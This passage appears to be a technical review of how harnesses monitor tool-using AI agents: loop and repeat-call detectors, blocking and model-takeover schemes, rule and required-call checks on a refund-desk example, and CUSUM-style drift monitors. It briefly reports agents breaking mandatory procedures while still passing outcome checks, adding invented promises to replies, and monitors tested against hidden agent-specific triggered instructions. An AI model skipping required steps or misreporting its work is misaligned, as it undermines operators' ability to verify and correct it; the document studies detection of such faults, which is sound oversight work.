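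Yang and colleagues also raised the threshold for identical calls from two to three based on the pilot. In the unassisted runs of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent made two identical calls in a row on three occasions, and each time it then tried something else on its own. Three cases are weak evidence, but waiting for one more call wastes very little.

### Cases that exact matching gets wrong

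Polling, which means checking repeatedly whether a job has finished, looks exactly like a loop when each answer is "still building". If the tool reports "43% complete" and then "47% complete", adding the observation to the signature keeps the checks from counting as repeats. If the answers don't change, the monitor needs an exception. *Tool-loop detection*, from the documentation for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, lists a separate detector for known polling tools. OpenRouter lets developers override the response for a particular tool, for example by recording its repeats without blocking them.

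Rereading a file after an edit is easier to handle because the observation or the state has changed, but a detector that compares only tools and arguments can still block it.

An exact comparison misses repeats when incidental details change. For example, a test command might report "12 passed in 0.42 s" and then "12 passed in 0.45 s". When OpenClaw compares the results of shell commands, it ignores run times, process numbers, session numbers and working directories. The same problem arises if the model puts the current time into a tool's arguments. OpenRouter lets developers choose which arguments to compare for each tool, such as the command and the folder it runs in. Leaving out too much can create false repeats. If the folder were left out, running the same tests in two projects would look like a repeated call.

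A model may also request several calls at once, such as five identical searches in a single output. OpenRouter counts these as one, because it counts a repeat only when the model makes the same call again after receiving the result. Bui's pseudocode adds all five fingerprints before it checks the counts, so it raises an alarm before any of the searches has run. The five searches are wasteful, but they don't show that the agent is ignoring results.

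Exact matching misses reworded searches. "Payment server architecture" and "architecture of the payment server" have different fingerprints but may return the same pages. A monitor could compare only the results, but search rankings often shift slightly, so those may not match exactly either. Catching these repeats reliably requires comparing meaning, for example with embeddings.

OpenHands compares an action's tool name, its content and the thought that the model wrote with it. It would therefore miss even identical repeated calls if the model phrased its thought differently each time.

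### What existing agents use

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agent harnesses, mostly in versions from July 2026. Several detected repeats in some form, and others had only general limits, such as a cap on the number of steps. Claude Code, Codex and Pi (a deliberately minimal coding agent) had no automatic stuck detection of any kind. The Claude Code result comes from a March 2026 source snapshot, and the released product may have changed since. The table combines these findings with the designs described above and with the research harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

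| System | What it counts | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, SDK 1.34.0 | Identical action-observation pairs | 4 | Marks the agent as stuck and can halt it |
| OpenHands, SDK 1.34.0 | The same action ending in an error | 3 | Same |
| OpenDev | Same tool and arguments in the last 20 calls | 3 | Warns and skips the calls, then asks the user |
| OpenCode 1.17.18 | Identical calls in a row | 3 | Asks the user |
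| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | Identical calls | 5 | Ends the loop |
| Hermes 0.18.2 | Identical failed calls | 2, then 8 | Warns, then halts; halting is off by default |
| Fan and colleagues' harness | Identical calls in a row | 5 | Reminds the agent once |
| Fan and colleagues' harness | Identical failed calls in a row | 5, then 8 | Reminds the agent, then ends the run |
| OpenClaw | Repeats within the last 30 calls | 10, then 20 | Warns, then blocks; off by default |
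| Claude Code (March 2026), Codex 0.144.1, Pi 0.80.6 | Nothing | None | None |

Several of these systems act sooner or more forcefully when the repeated calls fail. Healthy repetition, such as polling and rereading, normally succeeds, so repeated errors are more likely to indicate a problem.

Some detectors also look for repetition outside tool calls. OpenHands flags an agent that sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress. Gemini CLI stops after ten identical pieces of text, and after 30 turns it also has a model check at intervals whether the agent is looping.

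The OpenHands documentation demonstrates its detector by telling an agent to list a folder five times in a row. The detector marks the agent as stuck after the fourth time, although the agent is doing what the user asked. A repeat counter has no information about the task, so it cannot avoid such false alarms.

OpenClaw keeps a history of 30 calls, warns at 10 repetitions and blocks at 20. If an agent alternates between two calls, each can appear at most 15 times in that history. Counting each call separately could then trigger the warning but never the block, so alternating calls need their own detector. OpenClaw has a separate "ping-pong" detector for this pattern.

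OpenClaw leaves these detectors off by default and recommends them mainly for smaller models, but it turns on a narrower check by default. After a run exceeds the model's input limit and the harness compresses the history, this check compares the next three calls and ends the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. The first call may recover a result that compression dropped, but the second and third add nothing new.

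Agents without repeat detection can still have other limits. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, has optional caps on turns, tokens and cost. Such caps end a loop only once the agent reaches them, and they also end healthy runs that need to go past them. Pi has no cap on turns or cost either, and its documentation describes this as a deliberate choice.

These different thresholds also affect how to read published loop rates. Chen and colleagues count a run with a single repeat as looping, but of the detectors in the table, only Hermes would react to it, and only if both calls had failed.

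## Whether repeated calls predict failure and whether blocking them helps

A repeat counter is a useful alarm if failing runs contain more repeated calls than successful ones. Even then, having the harness block repeated calls may not help, because a loop can result from a problem that blocking does not fix.

### Loops and failure in coding tasks

Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls. The agents worked with compressed histories, and one exact repeat made a run count as looping. Looping runs failed more often in all six models, including these four:

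| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% | About 63% | About 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% | 49% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% | 70% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% | 68% | 24% |

The last two columns are calculated from the failure rates and the share of runs that looped. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 103 of 300 runs. It failed in 49 of those runs and in 23 of the other 197. A monitor that flagged every looping run would catch 49 of the 72 failures and wrongly flag 54 of the 228 healthy runs. The Qwen3-8B values are approximate because its loop rate comes from a different set of tasks.

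This is better than chance but produces too many false alarms for a monitor that stops runs. Task difficulty may also explain part of the association, because hard tasks take more steps and repeats become more common as a run goes on. With compression, 4% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were repeats, compared with 43% of steps 16 to 20.

Chen and colleagues also tested other definitions of repetition on Qwen3-8B runs with full histories. For each pattern, they compared the odds of failure (failed runs divided by successful ones) in runs with and without it. The odds were 1.62 times as high in runs with an exact loop, and 2.00 times as high in runs where the agent repeated a call and got a new observation. Requiring identical observations is a good way to find wasted calls, but here it did not make repeats a better predictor of failure. Near-duplicates, such as calls with slightly different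 arguments, were more common in successful runs (0.68 times the odds of failure), so a monitor that flagged every near-duplicate would mostly flag normal exploration.

### Why compression leads to more loops

Some models looped more often when the harness compressed their history by summarising it. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% when the harness summarised histories longer than 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048. On tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often with compression (43.7%) as without it (44.0%).

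To find out why agents repeat calls, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B runs, each cut off just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without it, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Since the two versions differed only in the record, this is good evidence that losing it causes repeats.

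Keeping a record of past calls in the prompt does not reliably stop an agent from repeating them, though. A quarter of the compressed runs repeated a call that the prompt still contained word for word. Summaries with a ledger of past actions did not help either, and 62.7% of the runs that used them looped. Compression does not affect a repeat counter, because the harness stores the counter's fingerprints outside the prompt. The counter can detect a repeat even when the agent no longer has a record of the earlier call.

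### Repeats as an alarm in text games

The association is much stronger in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. Their fast decision model, Jev, did household tasks in ALFWorld, navigation and retrieval tasks in MapReader, and cooking tasks in TextWorld, with a limit of 100 actions per run. A repeat here means taking the same action in the same observed state for at least the third time.

| | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
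|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 134 | 100 | 100 |
| Failed runs | 30 | 61 | 46 |
| Runs with a repeat | 44 | 64 | 51 |
| Failed runs with a repeat | 30 | 61 | 44 |
| Precision | 68% | 95% | 86% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate | 13% | 8% | 13% |

The 100-action limit explains much of this. Every failed ALFWorld and MapReader run used all 100 actions, as did 43 of the 46 failed cooking runs. An agent that takes 100 actions in a small game without finishing will almost inevitably repeat some of them. Judging by the step counts, successful MapReader runs averaged about 11 actions, so a step counter could have separated most of them from the failures.

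These recall figures also include repeats anywhere in the run, even as late as action 95, when an alarm would be of little use. We can infer little from them about agents that can fail by confidently submitting a wrong answer after a few steps.

### Blocking repeated calls

Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The share of Qwen3-8B runs that executed a repeated call with the same observation fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but task success barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It used slightly more tokens because it had to write each call before the harness could refuse it.

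Yu and colleagues had more success with a method called Rank. At the third attempt, the harness took Jev's highest-scoring action that had not reached the limit. The success rate rose from 77.6% to 88.8% on ALFWorld, from 39% to 62% on MapReader and from 54% to 66% on cooking, without a larger model.

One difference is that, after a block, Qwen3-8B got back a result it had already received and could request the same call again, while Rank immediately took a different action, which could change the state of the game. Switching actions is easy when the model scores a fixed list of them, but most tool-using agents write their calls as text, so the harness has no second choice ready.

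The blocker also refused the second identical call, even if the environment had changed in between, whereas Yu and colleagues waited for a third attempt in the same state. In unblocked runs, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, so the blocker probably withheld some useful results.

Qwen3-8B also failed for many reasons other than loops. Its loop-free runs failed 67.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% for its looping runs, which made up 57.3% of the total. If blocking lowered the failure rate of looping runs to 67.7%, overall success would rise by 0.573 × (84.9 − 67.7), or about 10 percentage points. Jev had more to gain from blocking on MapReader, where all 36 runs without a repeat succeeded.

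Even there, stopping repeats did not solve most of the stuck tasks. Rank cut repeated actions on MapReader from 5,462 to 42, yet 38 of the 100 runs still failed. On cooking tasks, it reduced the runs that hit the action limit from 43 to 21, but an agent that is no longer stuck has more chances to ruin an ingredient, and the runs lost to an irreversible mistake rose from 3 to 13.

Chen and colleagues mainly propose training the agent instead of blocking its calls. Their method, DeLoop, finds a looping action in a stored run and pairs it with the first later action that breaks the loop. It then trains the model to prefer the loop-breaking action to the looping one, given the history before the loop. The training needs no correct answers or human labels, but it requires access to the model's weights.

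| Model | Loop rate before and after | Success before and after | Steps per task before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

For the smallest model, removing loops mainly saved steps. After training, it answered 164 of the 300 tasks within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of runs on these tasks, the same as before training, but took 2.7 steps instead of 13.0. The larger models also succeeded more often after training, which suggests that loops had caused some of their failures, although the training may have changed other behaviour too.

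A puzzle experiment gives similar evidence but is harder to interpret. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had GPT-4o, an older model, open a simulated lockbox by moving its parts in the right order. They sometimes told the model the opposite of what its action had done. When they reversed 40% of the reported outcomes, success rose from 23% to about 66%, and the probability of a loop fell by about 26%. Success was also lower in conditions with more loops (a correlation of −0.69). But false feedback affects more than repetition, so this does not prove that fewer loops caused the improvement.

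### Letting a larger model take over

Yu and colleagues' own method, LoopRoute, uses the same alarm as Rank, but the harness then discards Jev's choice and has a larger language model take two actions. Jev then continues with the updated history, and the larger model can take over again if Jev repeats a call again.

Each cell below gives the success rate, the average time spent on model requests and the average cost per task in US cents.

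| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6%, 13 s, 0.7¢ | 39%, 21 s, 0.6¢ | 54%, 17 s, 1.0¢ |
| Jev with Rank | 88.8%, 13 s, 0.6¢ | 62%, 16 s, 0.5¢ | 66%, 13 s, 0.8¢ |
| Jev with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takeovers | 94.8%, 24 s, 0.7¢ | 97%, 102 s, 0.8¢ | 83%, 92 s, 1.3¢ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash throughout | 94.0%, 157 s, 2.4¢ | 98%, 193 s, 1.2¢ | 92%, 198 s, 2.2¢ |
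| Jev with GPT-6 Astra takeovers | 100%, 19 s, 5.3¢ | 100%, 85 s, 17.7¢ | 83%, 80 s, 27.0¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra throughout | 100%, 65 s, 46.0¢ | 100%, 162 s, 45.8¢ | 100%, 194 s, 75.2¢ |

With GPT-6 Astra, takeovers cut the cost of ALFWorld by almost 90% without losing any successes. Takeovers were faster and cheaper than using the larger model throughout in 20 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven larger models and three benchmarks. The exception was Qwen3.8-Flash on MapReader. When used throughout, it solved every task for 0.4 cents, which was less than the cost of Jev alone, so there was no reason to start with Jev.

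Some of the benefit could come just from having a better model choose some of the actions. To test this, Yu and colleagues had GLM-5.3 step in at random moments, about as often as it did under LoopRoute. The agent solved 74% of MapReader tasks and 75% of cooking tasks with random help, compared with 99% and 86% when repeats triggered the help. But GLM-5.3 took only one action at a time in the random test, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of two consecutive actions.

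On 60 additional tasks, calling the larger model for help after two earlier copies of an action took 833 requests, compared with 1,006 after one copy and 975 after three. It solved as many tasks as intervening after one copy and more than intervening after three. With only 20 tasks per benchmark, this is weak evidence for any particular threshold. On ALFWorld, adding a second trigger for low confidence scores from Jev increased requests from 230 to 399 without solving more tasks overall.

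LoopRoute also worked with five other decision models, but success rates don't show how much of the work the larger model did. A model called Laya solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88% with takeovers by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These runs took 1,763 requests to DeepSeek, slightly more than the 1,740 DeepSeek needed to do all the tasks by itself.

Checking for repeated calls also can't prevent failures caused by a single mistake. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking tasks by itself but only 83 when it shared them with Jev. In all 17 failures, Jev took an irreversible action that lost the game. A harness would need a separate check before such actions.

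### Why small models repeat a call that just failed

Repeating a call after an error is a special case because the agent has just seen evidence that the call does not work. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash often sent the same call again after an error or an empty result. When it chose its calls one step at a time, it repeated at least one call exactly in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. The share rose to 66.9% on one of them when the search tool returned only its top result. Under normal conditions, planning the calls in advance reduced repeats to 1.9% and 5.9% on the two benchmarks.

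In much smaller models, a failed call in the history can make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools (*Feedback That Backfires*, 2026). Each test started with a call that a fixed edit had made wrong, such as removing a required argument. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that exact call before and after the failed attempt appeared in its history.

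After the failure, the average probability of the failed call among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 27% to 43% for three models from the SmolLM2 family and 0% to 3% for the other three models.

Gumaan separated the effect of the call's text from that of the error message by adding a version with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." For a context *C*, a failed call *a*, an error message *e* and a neutral reply *n*:

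- Copying effect = log *p*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log *p*(*a* | *C*)
- Message effect = log *p*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log *p*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)

Adding the two cancels the neutral term and leaves the total change in the log-probability of repeating the call. Copying accounted for 83% of that change. Shorter or more detailed error messages made no measurable difference, but quoting the failed call in the message made another repeat more likely, as did each further failure of the same call.

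Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks with up to six steps each. The last column gives the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call in the same run.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
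| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Keeps both but bans the failed text from the model's output | 42% | 8% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the failed step did worst because it restored the context that had produced the mistake, and with deterministic output the model made the same mistake again. The planted errors in the earlier test were different because the model had not chosen them. Keeping the failed call in the history makes a small model more likely to copy it, but removing all trace of the failure leaves nothing in the context to prompt a different call.

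Banning repeated calls removed most of them, but the model didn't solve any more tasks. In one run, it kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. It also often wrote prose where a call was needed, which a repeat detector can't fix. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did raise its success rate, but the drop in repeats could have been chance, so something else may have caused the improvement.

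Blocking repeated calls can matter much more in other harnesses. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested Mingbird, a harness they designed for small models, on 18 tasks that each required the agent to produce files. With a model of 750 million parameters, removing the rule that blocks repeated calls lowered the average score by 0.411 on a scale up to 1, and eight tasks ended without any of the required files. Removing all six of Mingbird's checks for finished work had no clear effect on the score with the same model. These results cover only one model and 18 tasks.

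## Tracking actions against counts, rules and required steps

A repeat counter needs no information about the task. It can detect that an agent ran the same search five times, but not that the agent paid a refund without checking who had asked for it. Detecting the missed check requires action tracking, in which the harness keeps a running record of the agent's actions and compares it with stated expectations, such as a maximum number of steps or a call that must come before another one.

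### The action record

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system for groups of cooperating agents, logs when the application and each agent start and finish, as well as every model call, tool use and error. For each tool use, it records the agent's identity, the tool's name, its input and output, and how many times the agent has used that tool so far. For each model call, it records the duration and the number of tokens.

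From these events, a harness can calculate further values and update them after each step. The expectations in the last column are invented.

| Value | Update after each step | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per tool | Add one to that tool's count | At most one refund per order |
| Error streak | Add one after an error, reset to zero after a success | No more than four errors in a row |
| Steps since the last file change | Add one, or reset to zero if a file changed | A coding agent changes a file at least every 30 steps |
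| Spending | Add the price of tokens and paid calls | Under $5 per run |
| Phase | Move on when the call that closes a phase succeeds | No edits before the agent has read the code |
| Required calls still missing | Remove a call from the list once it succeeds | The list is empty when the agent finishes |

Whether the harness should count attempts or successes depends on the rule. A required call should come off the list of missing calls only when it succeeds, so a failed identity check stays on the list. A refund limit should count attempts, because a payment tool that times out may still have sent the money, and a harness that counts only confirmed refunds would let the agent pay twice. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls against formally verified rules, supports a limit of one change even if the agent retries after an uncertain response.

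### Loop index, step limit and learned features

The agent loop index of Chintada and colleagues is the share of calls in a run that go to an agent already called in that run, so computing it needs no data from other runs. Suppose a coordinating agent calls the inventory agent four times and the payment and shipping agents once each. Three of the six calls are repeats, so the index is 0.5. The index would be the same whether the inventory agent was stuck or had looked up four different products, and Chintada and colleagues warn that a high value does not prove there was an error.

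Their limit on run length, by contrast, is the 95th percentile of the step counts in earlier runs, where each call to an agent or a tool is a step. About one ordinary run in twenty will therefore exceed it. If the limit comes from only 20 recent runs, the default window for many of their measures, one or two unusually long runs can set it.

The full detector, which combines these values with failure rates and other counts, caught 63% to 100% of failing runs. Most runs in these tests failed, which makes that result less impressive. On the sales tasks with the model Granite-8B, the published rates imply that about 71% of runs failed, so alarms raised at random would have been right about 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the detector's alarms. The detector did better with Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a set of tasks across everyday apps, where about half the runs failed and 71% of alarms were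 right. None of these results isolates the effect of the loop index or the step limit.

Solomon and colleagues train a small neural network to learn what is normal. For each agent's work, they calculate 35 features, including tool failures, distinct tools used, consecutive repeated actions, tokens and durations. One feature is the entropy of the actions, which measures how evenly they are spread across types. If *p_i* is the share of actions of type *i*, entropy is −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i*. An agent that only searches scores 0, and one that divides its actions evenly among four types scores 2.

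The network learns to reproduce the features of healthy runs, and a large error on a new run triggers an alarm. Training used more than 2,000 healthy runs per application. The table shows results for the version that uses only these features, without embeddings of the agents' text.

| Problem | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that lure the agent into following link after link | 97% | 9% |
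| A prompt that makes the agent produce unreadable output and retry | 100% | 40% |
| Invented or unsupported answers | 64% | 13% |
| A hidden instruction that activates for one named agent | 58% | 40% |
| False information in the agent's database | 80% | 75% |

The features work well when the problem changes how much the agent does. But an agent that reads a false document can make the same calls as one that reads a true document, and in such cases the monitor flagged healthy runs almost as often as faulty ones. The monitor took 3 to 10 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5 to 18 seconds for a GPT-4o judge. However, Solomon and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using labelled failures, which an operator may not have for a new agent.

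### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

An operator can also write an expectation down as a rule. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for this. Each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions, and a response if all the conditions hold. In the paper's example, the trigger is that the agent is about to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user.

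A rule can run before an action, after a change in the environment, or when the agent tries to finish. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for a coding agent and 1.11 milliseconds for a simulated household robot. Their runs averaged 25.4 and 9.8 seconds, so ten evaluations would add about 0.1% to either run. Responding to a triggered rule can take much longer, because some rules require an answer from the user.

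With rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, while its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so this result is little evidence of how well rules work against hazards nobody foresaw. In the coding test, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless on inspection.

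### Required calls and permitted results

A required-call check compares the record with the calls that a task requires. The agent may have to make a call before another action, such as verifying a customer's identity before making a payment, or after one, such as sending a confirmation after each refund.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) express both requirements as logical formulas and update each formula's status after every call. If the agent tries to pay before the identity check, the harness rejects the payment before it runs. A missing confirmation stays pending during the run. Just before the session ends, the harness reminds the agent of every pending call, and any call the agent still doesn't make counts as a failure. In a replay of recorded runs, these checks took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

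Some tasks must go through several phases in order. In *Sapien* (2026), an operator describes the allowed sequences of calls, and the harness permits a new call only if the run, with that call added, could still match one of them. The operator can mark steps whose order does not matter. For example, an agent may read two files in either order but must read both before editing. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a model to find the first unmet step in a workflow and passes it to the agent as guidance.

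A result-shape check tests whether a tool's result has a permitted format. For example, an identity check might be required to return a customer number and a status of either "verified" or "not verified". An empty reply or an error page would fail. A status of "not verified" would pass, so the rule for refunds must also check that the status is "verified". Neither test can detect a wrong value in the right format, such as a "verified" status for the wrong person.

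### A refund agent, step by step

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk whose payment tool refunds an order even if the agent has never checked whether the customer is eligible. The harness has to supply the missing discipline. The invented agent below works at a similar desk under four rules:

1. The agent must verify that the customer owns the order before paying a refund.
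2. It must also check eligibility first, and the refund must equal the amount that this check authorised.
3. It may pay at most one refund per order.
4. It must send a confirmation after each refund.

A customer asks for a refund on a lamp. She has two €60 orders, one for the lamp and one for headphones, and both are eligible.

| Run | What the agent does | Result of the rule checks |
|---|---|---|
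| A | Looks up the lamp order, checks eligibility, tries to refund €60 | Violation before payment: no identity check |
| B | Verifies identity, looks up the lamp order, checks eligibility, refunds €60, tries to finish | Violation at the end: no confirmation |
| C | Verifies identity, looks up the headphones order, checks eligibility, refunds €60, sends a confirmation | No violation |

In run A, the harness rejects the refund and tells the agent which step is missing, so the agent can verify the customer and try again. The harness must remove the rejected refund from the record, as Xiao and colleagues' system does. Otherwise, the limit of one refund per order would block the second attempt.

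In run B, the refund adds a confirmation to the list of missing calls. The harness can detect the omission only when the agent tries to finish, and it can then prompt the agent to send the confirmation before the run ends. If the run crashes first, someone has to find the missing confirmation in the log and send it.

In run C, the agent pays the right person the right amount for the wrong order. A rule that the order number must appear in the request would not help, because the customer wrote only "the lamp". To detect the mistake, a person or a model has to compare the meaning of her request with the contents of the order.

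Mohammadi's results show the same division. Eight rules caught all 200 runs with four types of planted fault, including all 50 in which the agent paid a refund without checking eligibility. These refunds were for the full price, which was the correct amount, and the customer got the usual reply, so nobody could have found the fault from the outcome. The rules caught none of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, and none of the 50 in which it added an invented promise to its reply, such as a courier collection the next morning.

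### Who writes the rules and how they age

Mohammadi added a ninth rule that required the calls in exactly the same order as in one correct run. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had skipped the refund policy, with no false alarms on 100 clean runs that followed the same script. But when a language model did the job, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed. In 25 of these 27, the agent had handed the case to a human more than once, and in 17 it had done so without an eligibility check, although handing over a case moves no money.

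Written procedures are a better source of rules. Xiao and colleagues had a model turn them into formulas, which their system translates back into ordinary language for a person to review. They tested the rules on SOPBench, a benchmark covering seven kinds of customer service, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Without checks, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks, and only 32% of forbidden tasks ended in a correct refusal. With the rules, those figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure in the prompt instead gave 64% and 94%, because the agent refused too many permitted tasks. The benchmark scores agents against the same procedures, so these results show that a harness can enforce a procedure, but not that the procedure is complete.

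Rules drafted by a model can be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, an older model, to write rules from examples. Its rules for protecting configuration files sometimes covered only the files in the examples. Its rule for preventing harmful spills banned a robot from pouring anything, including water for a houseplant.

Even a good rule can fail when tools are added or renamed if it identifies them by name. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recognises approval steps by looking for words such as "approve" or "permission" in a tool's name, so a tool called `disapprove_refund` would count as an approval. If a developer renames the payment tool, a rule tied to its old name will no longer trigger, and the log will show no violations. Blocking every tool that the rules don't list prevents this, but it also blocks new tools until someone updates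 the rules.

Learned expectations also go out of date. When Solomon and colleagues gave a travel-planning application a weather tool that was not in the training data, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. A monitor of this kind needs to learn from new healthy runs after the application's tools change. *PANDO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a system for web agents, keeps a confidence score for each learned rule and demotes rules that stop working.

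### Why activity is not progress

An agent can keep most of these counts within their limits without making progress. For example, if a coding agent repeatedly makes and undoes an edit, the number of steps since the last file change stays low.

A required call can also appear in the record without having any effect. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes two runs of a shop task in which the agent had to exchange a pair of boots. Both runs included the exchange call and passed the benchmark's check for it, but the shop's system accepted only one exchange. The call should count as done only if the tool's response confirms the right order and the requested status.

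An agent can reach the correct end state while violating mandatory constraints, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score and found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. One of these sums, 248 + 259 = 507, was correct, so a check for required calls would have flagged a right answer.

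Where possible, a measure of progress should come from the state of the task, such as the number of tests passed or required pages finished. The harness can then count the steps since that number last improved. A high count does not prove there is a problem, because an agent may need to read a lot of code before it can fix the first test.

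## Detecting a change in behaviour statistically

An agent can go wrong without repeating a call or breaking a written rule. Its tool calls may slow down, its errors may become slightly more frequent, or its messages may drift from their usual subject. Nobody can write a rule for every such change, but a monitor trained on healthy runs can raise an alarm when the steps of a new run stop resembling normal ones. It needs no examples of failure, which are scarce when an agent is new.

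### From telemetry to surprise

Dubey's monitor turns each step into numbers, predicts the next step's numbers, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adds up the errors over the run.

The basic version describes a step with 43 numbers in three groups, called channels. Thirty-two represent the step's output text, four summarise how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and the rest record the action's type, how long it took, how much output it produced and whether it failed. The text numbers come from hashing every sequence of three characters, so the monitor doesn't need an embedding model.

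The predictor is an echo-state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and never change. After each step, the network mixes the new telemetry into its previous state, so the state retains information about earlier steps that fades over time. Training fits only the final layer, which turns the state into a prediction. This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution, so fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

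The monitor divides each prediction error by the typical error on healthy runs and squares the result. The largest value in a channel is the step's surprise for that channel. Suppose the predictor expects 400 characters of output, is typically off by 100, and the step produces 700. If every other number in the channel is close to its prediction, the surprise is (300/100)² = 9. Dubey averages this over several networks with different random connections.

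### Adding up small surprises

One surprising step means little, because healthy runs also contain the occasional slow test or long file. A change that lasts is better evidence. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting lasting changes in quality control. It updates one number per step:

*S_t* = max(0, *S*_{*t*−1} + *z_t* − *k*), starting from *S*_0 = 0

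Here *z_t* is the surprise at step *t*, measured in standard deviations above the healthy average, and *k* is an allowance subtracted at every step. The monitor raises an alarm when *S_t* reaches a threshold. Without the maximum, a long quiet stretch would push the sum far below zero and delay a later alarm.

Suppose the average surprise rises from 0 to 1 and the allowance is 0.5. Each step then adds 0.5, and the sum reaches a threshold of 4 after eight steps. No single step looks extreme, because about one healthy step in six would score 1 or more if healthy surprise followed a normal distribution. The invented example below adds a run with more realistic variation and a run with one large spike.

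| Step after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady surprise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | **4.0** |
| Varying surprise | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | **4.3** |
| One spike | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

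Designers usually set the allowance to half the shift they want to detect quickly, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control. The chapter compares CUSUM with a simple chart that raises an alarm only when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The table gives the average number of observations until an alarm for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5.

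| Shift in standard deviations | Single observations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370.4 | 465.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and a shift of three slightly more slowly. These averages assume that observations are independent and normally distributed. Agent telemetry doesn't meet these assumptions, so an operator cannot take a threshold from a table like this.

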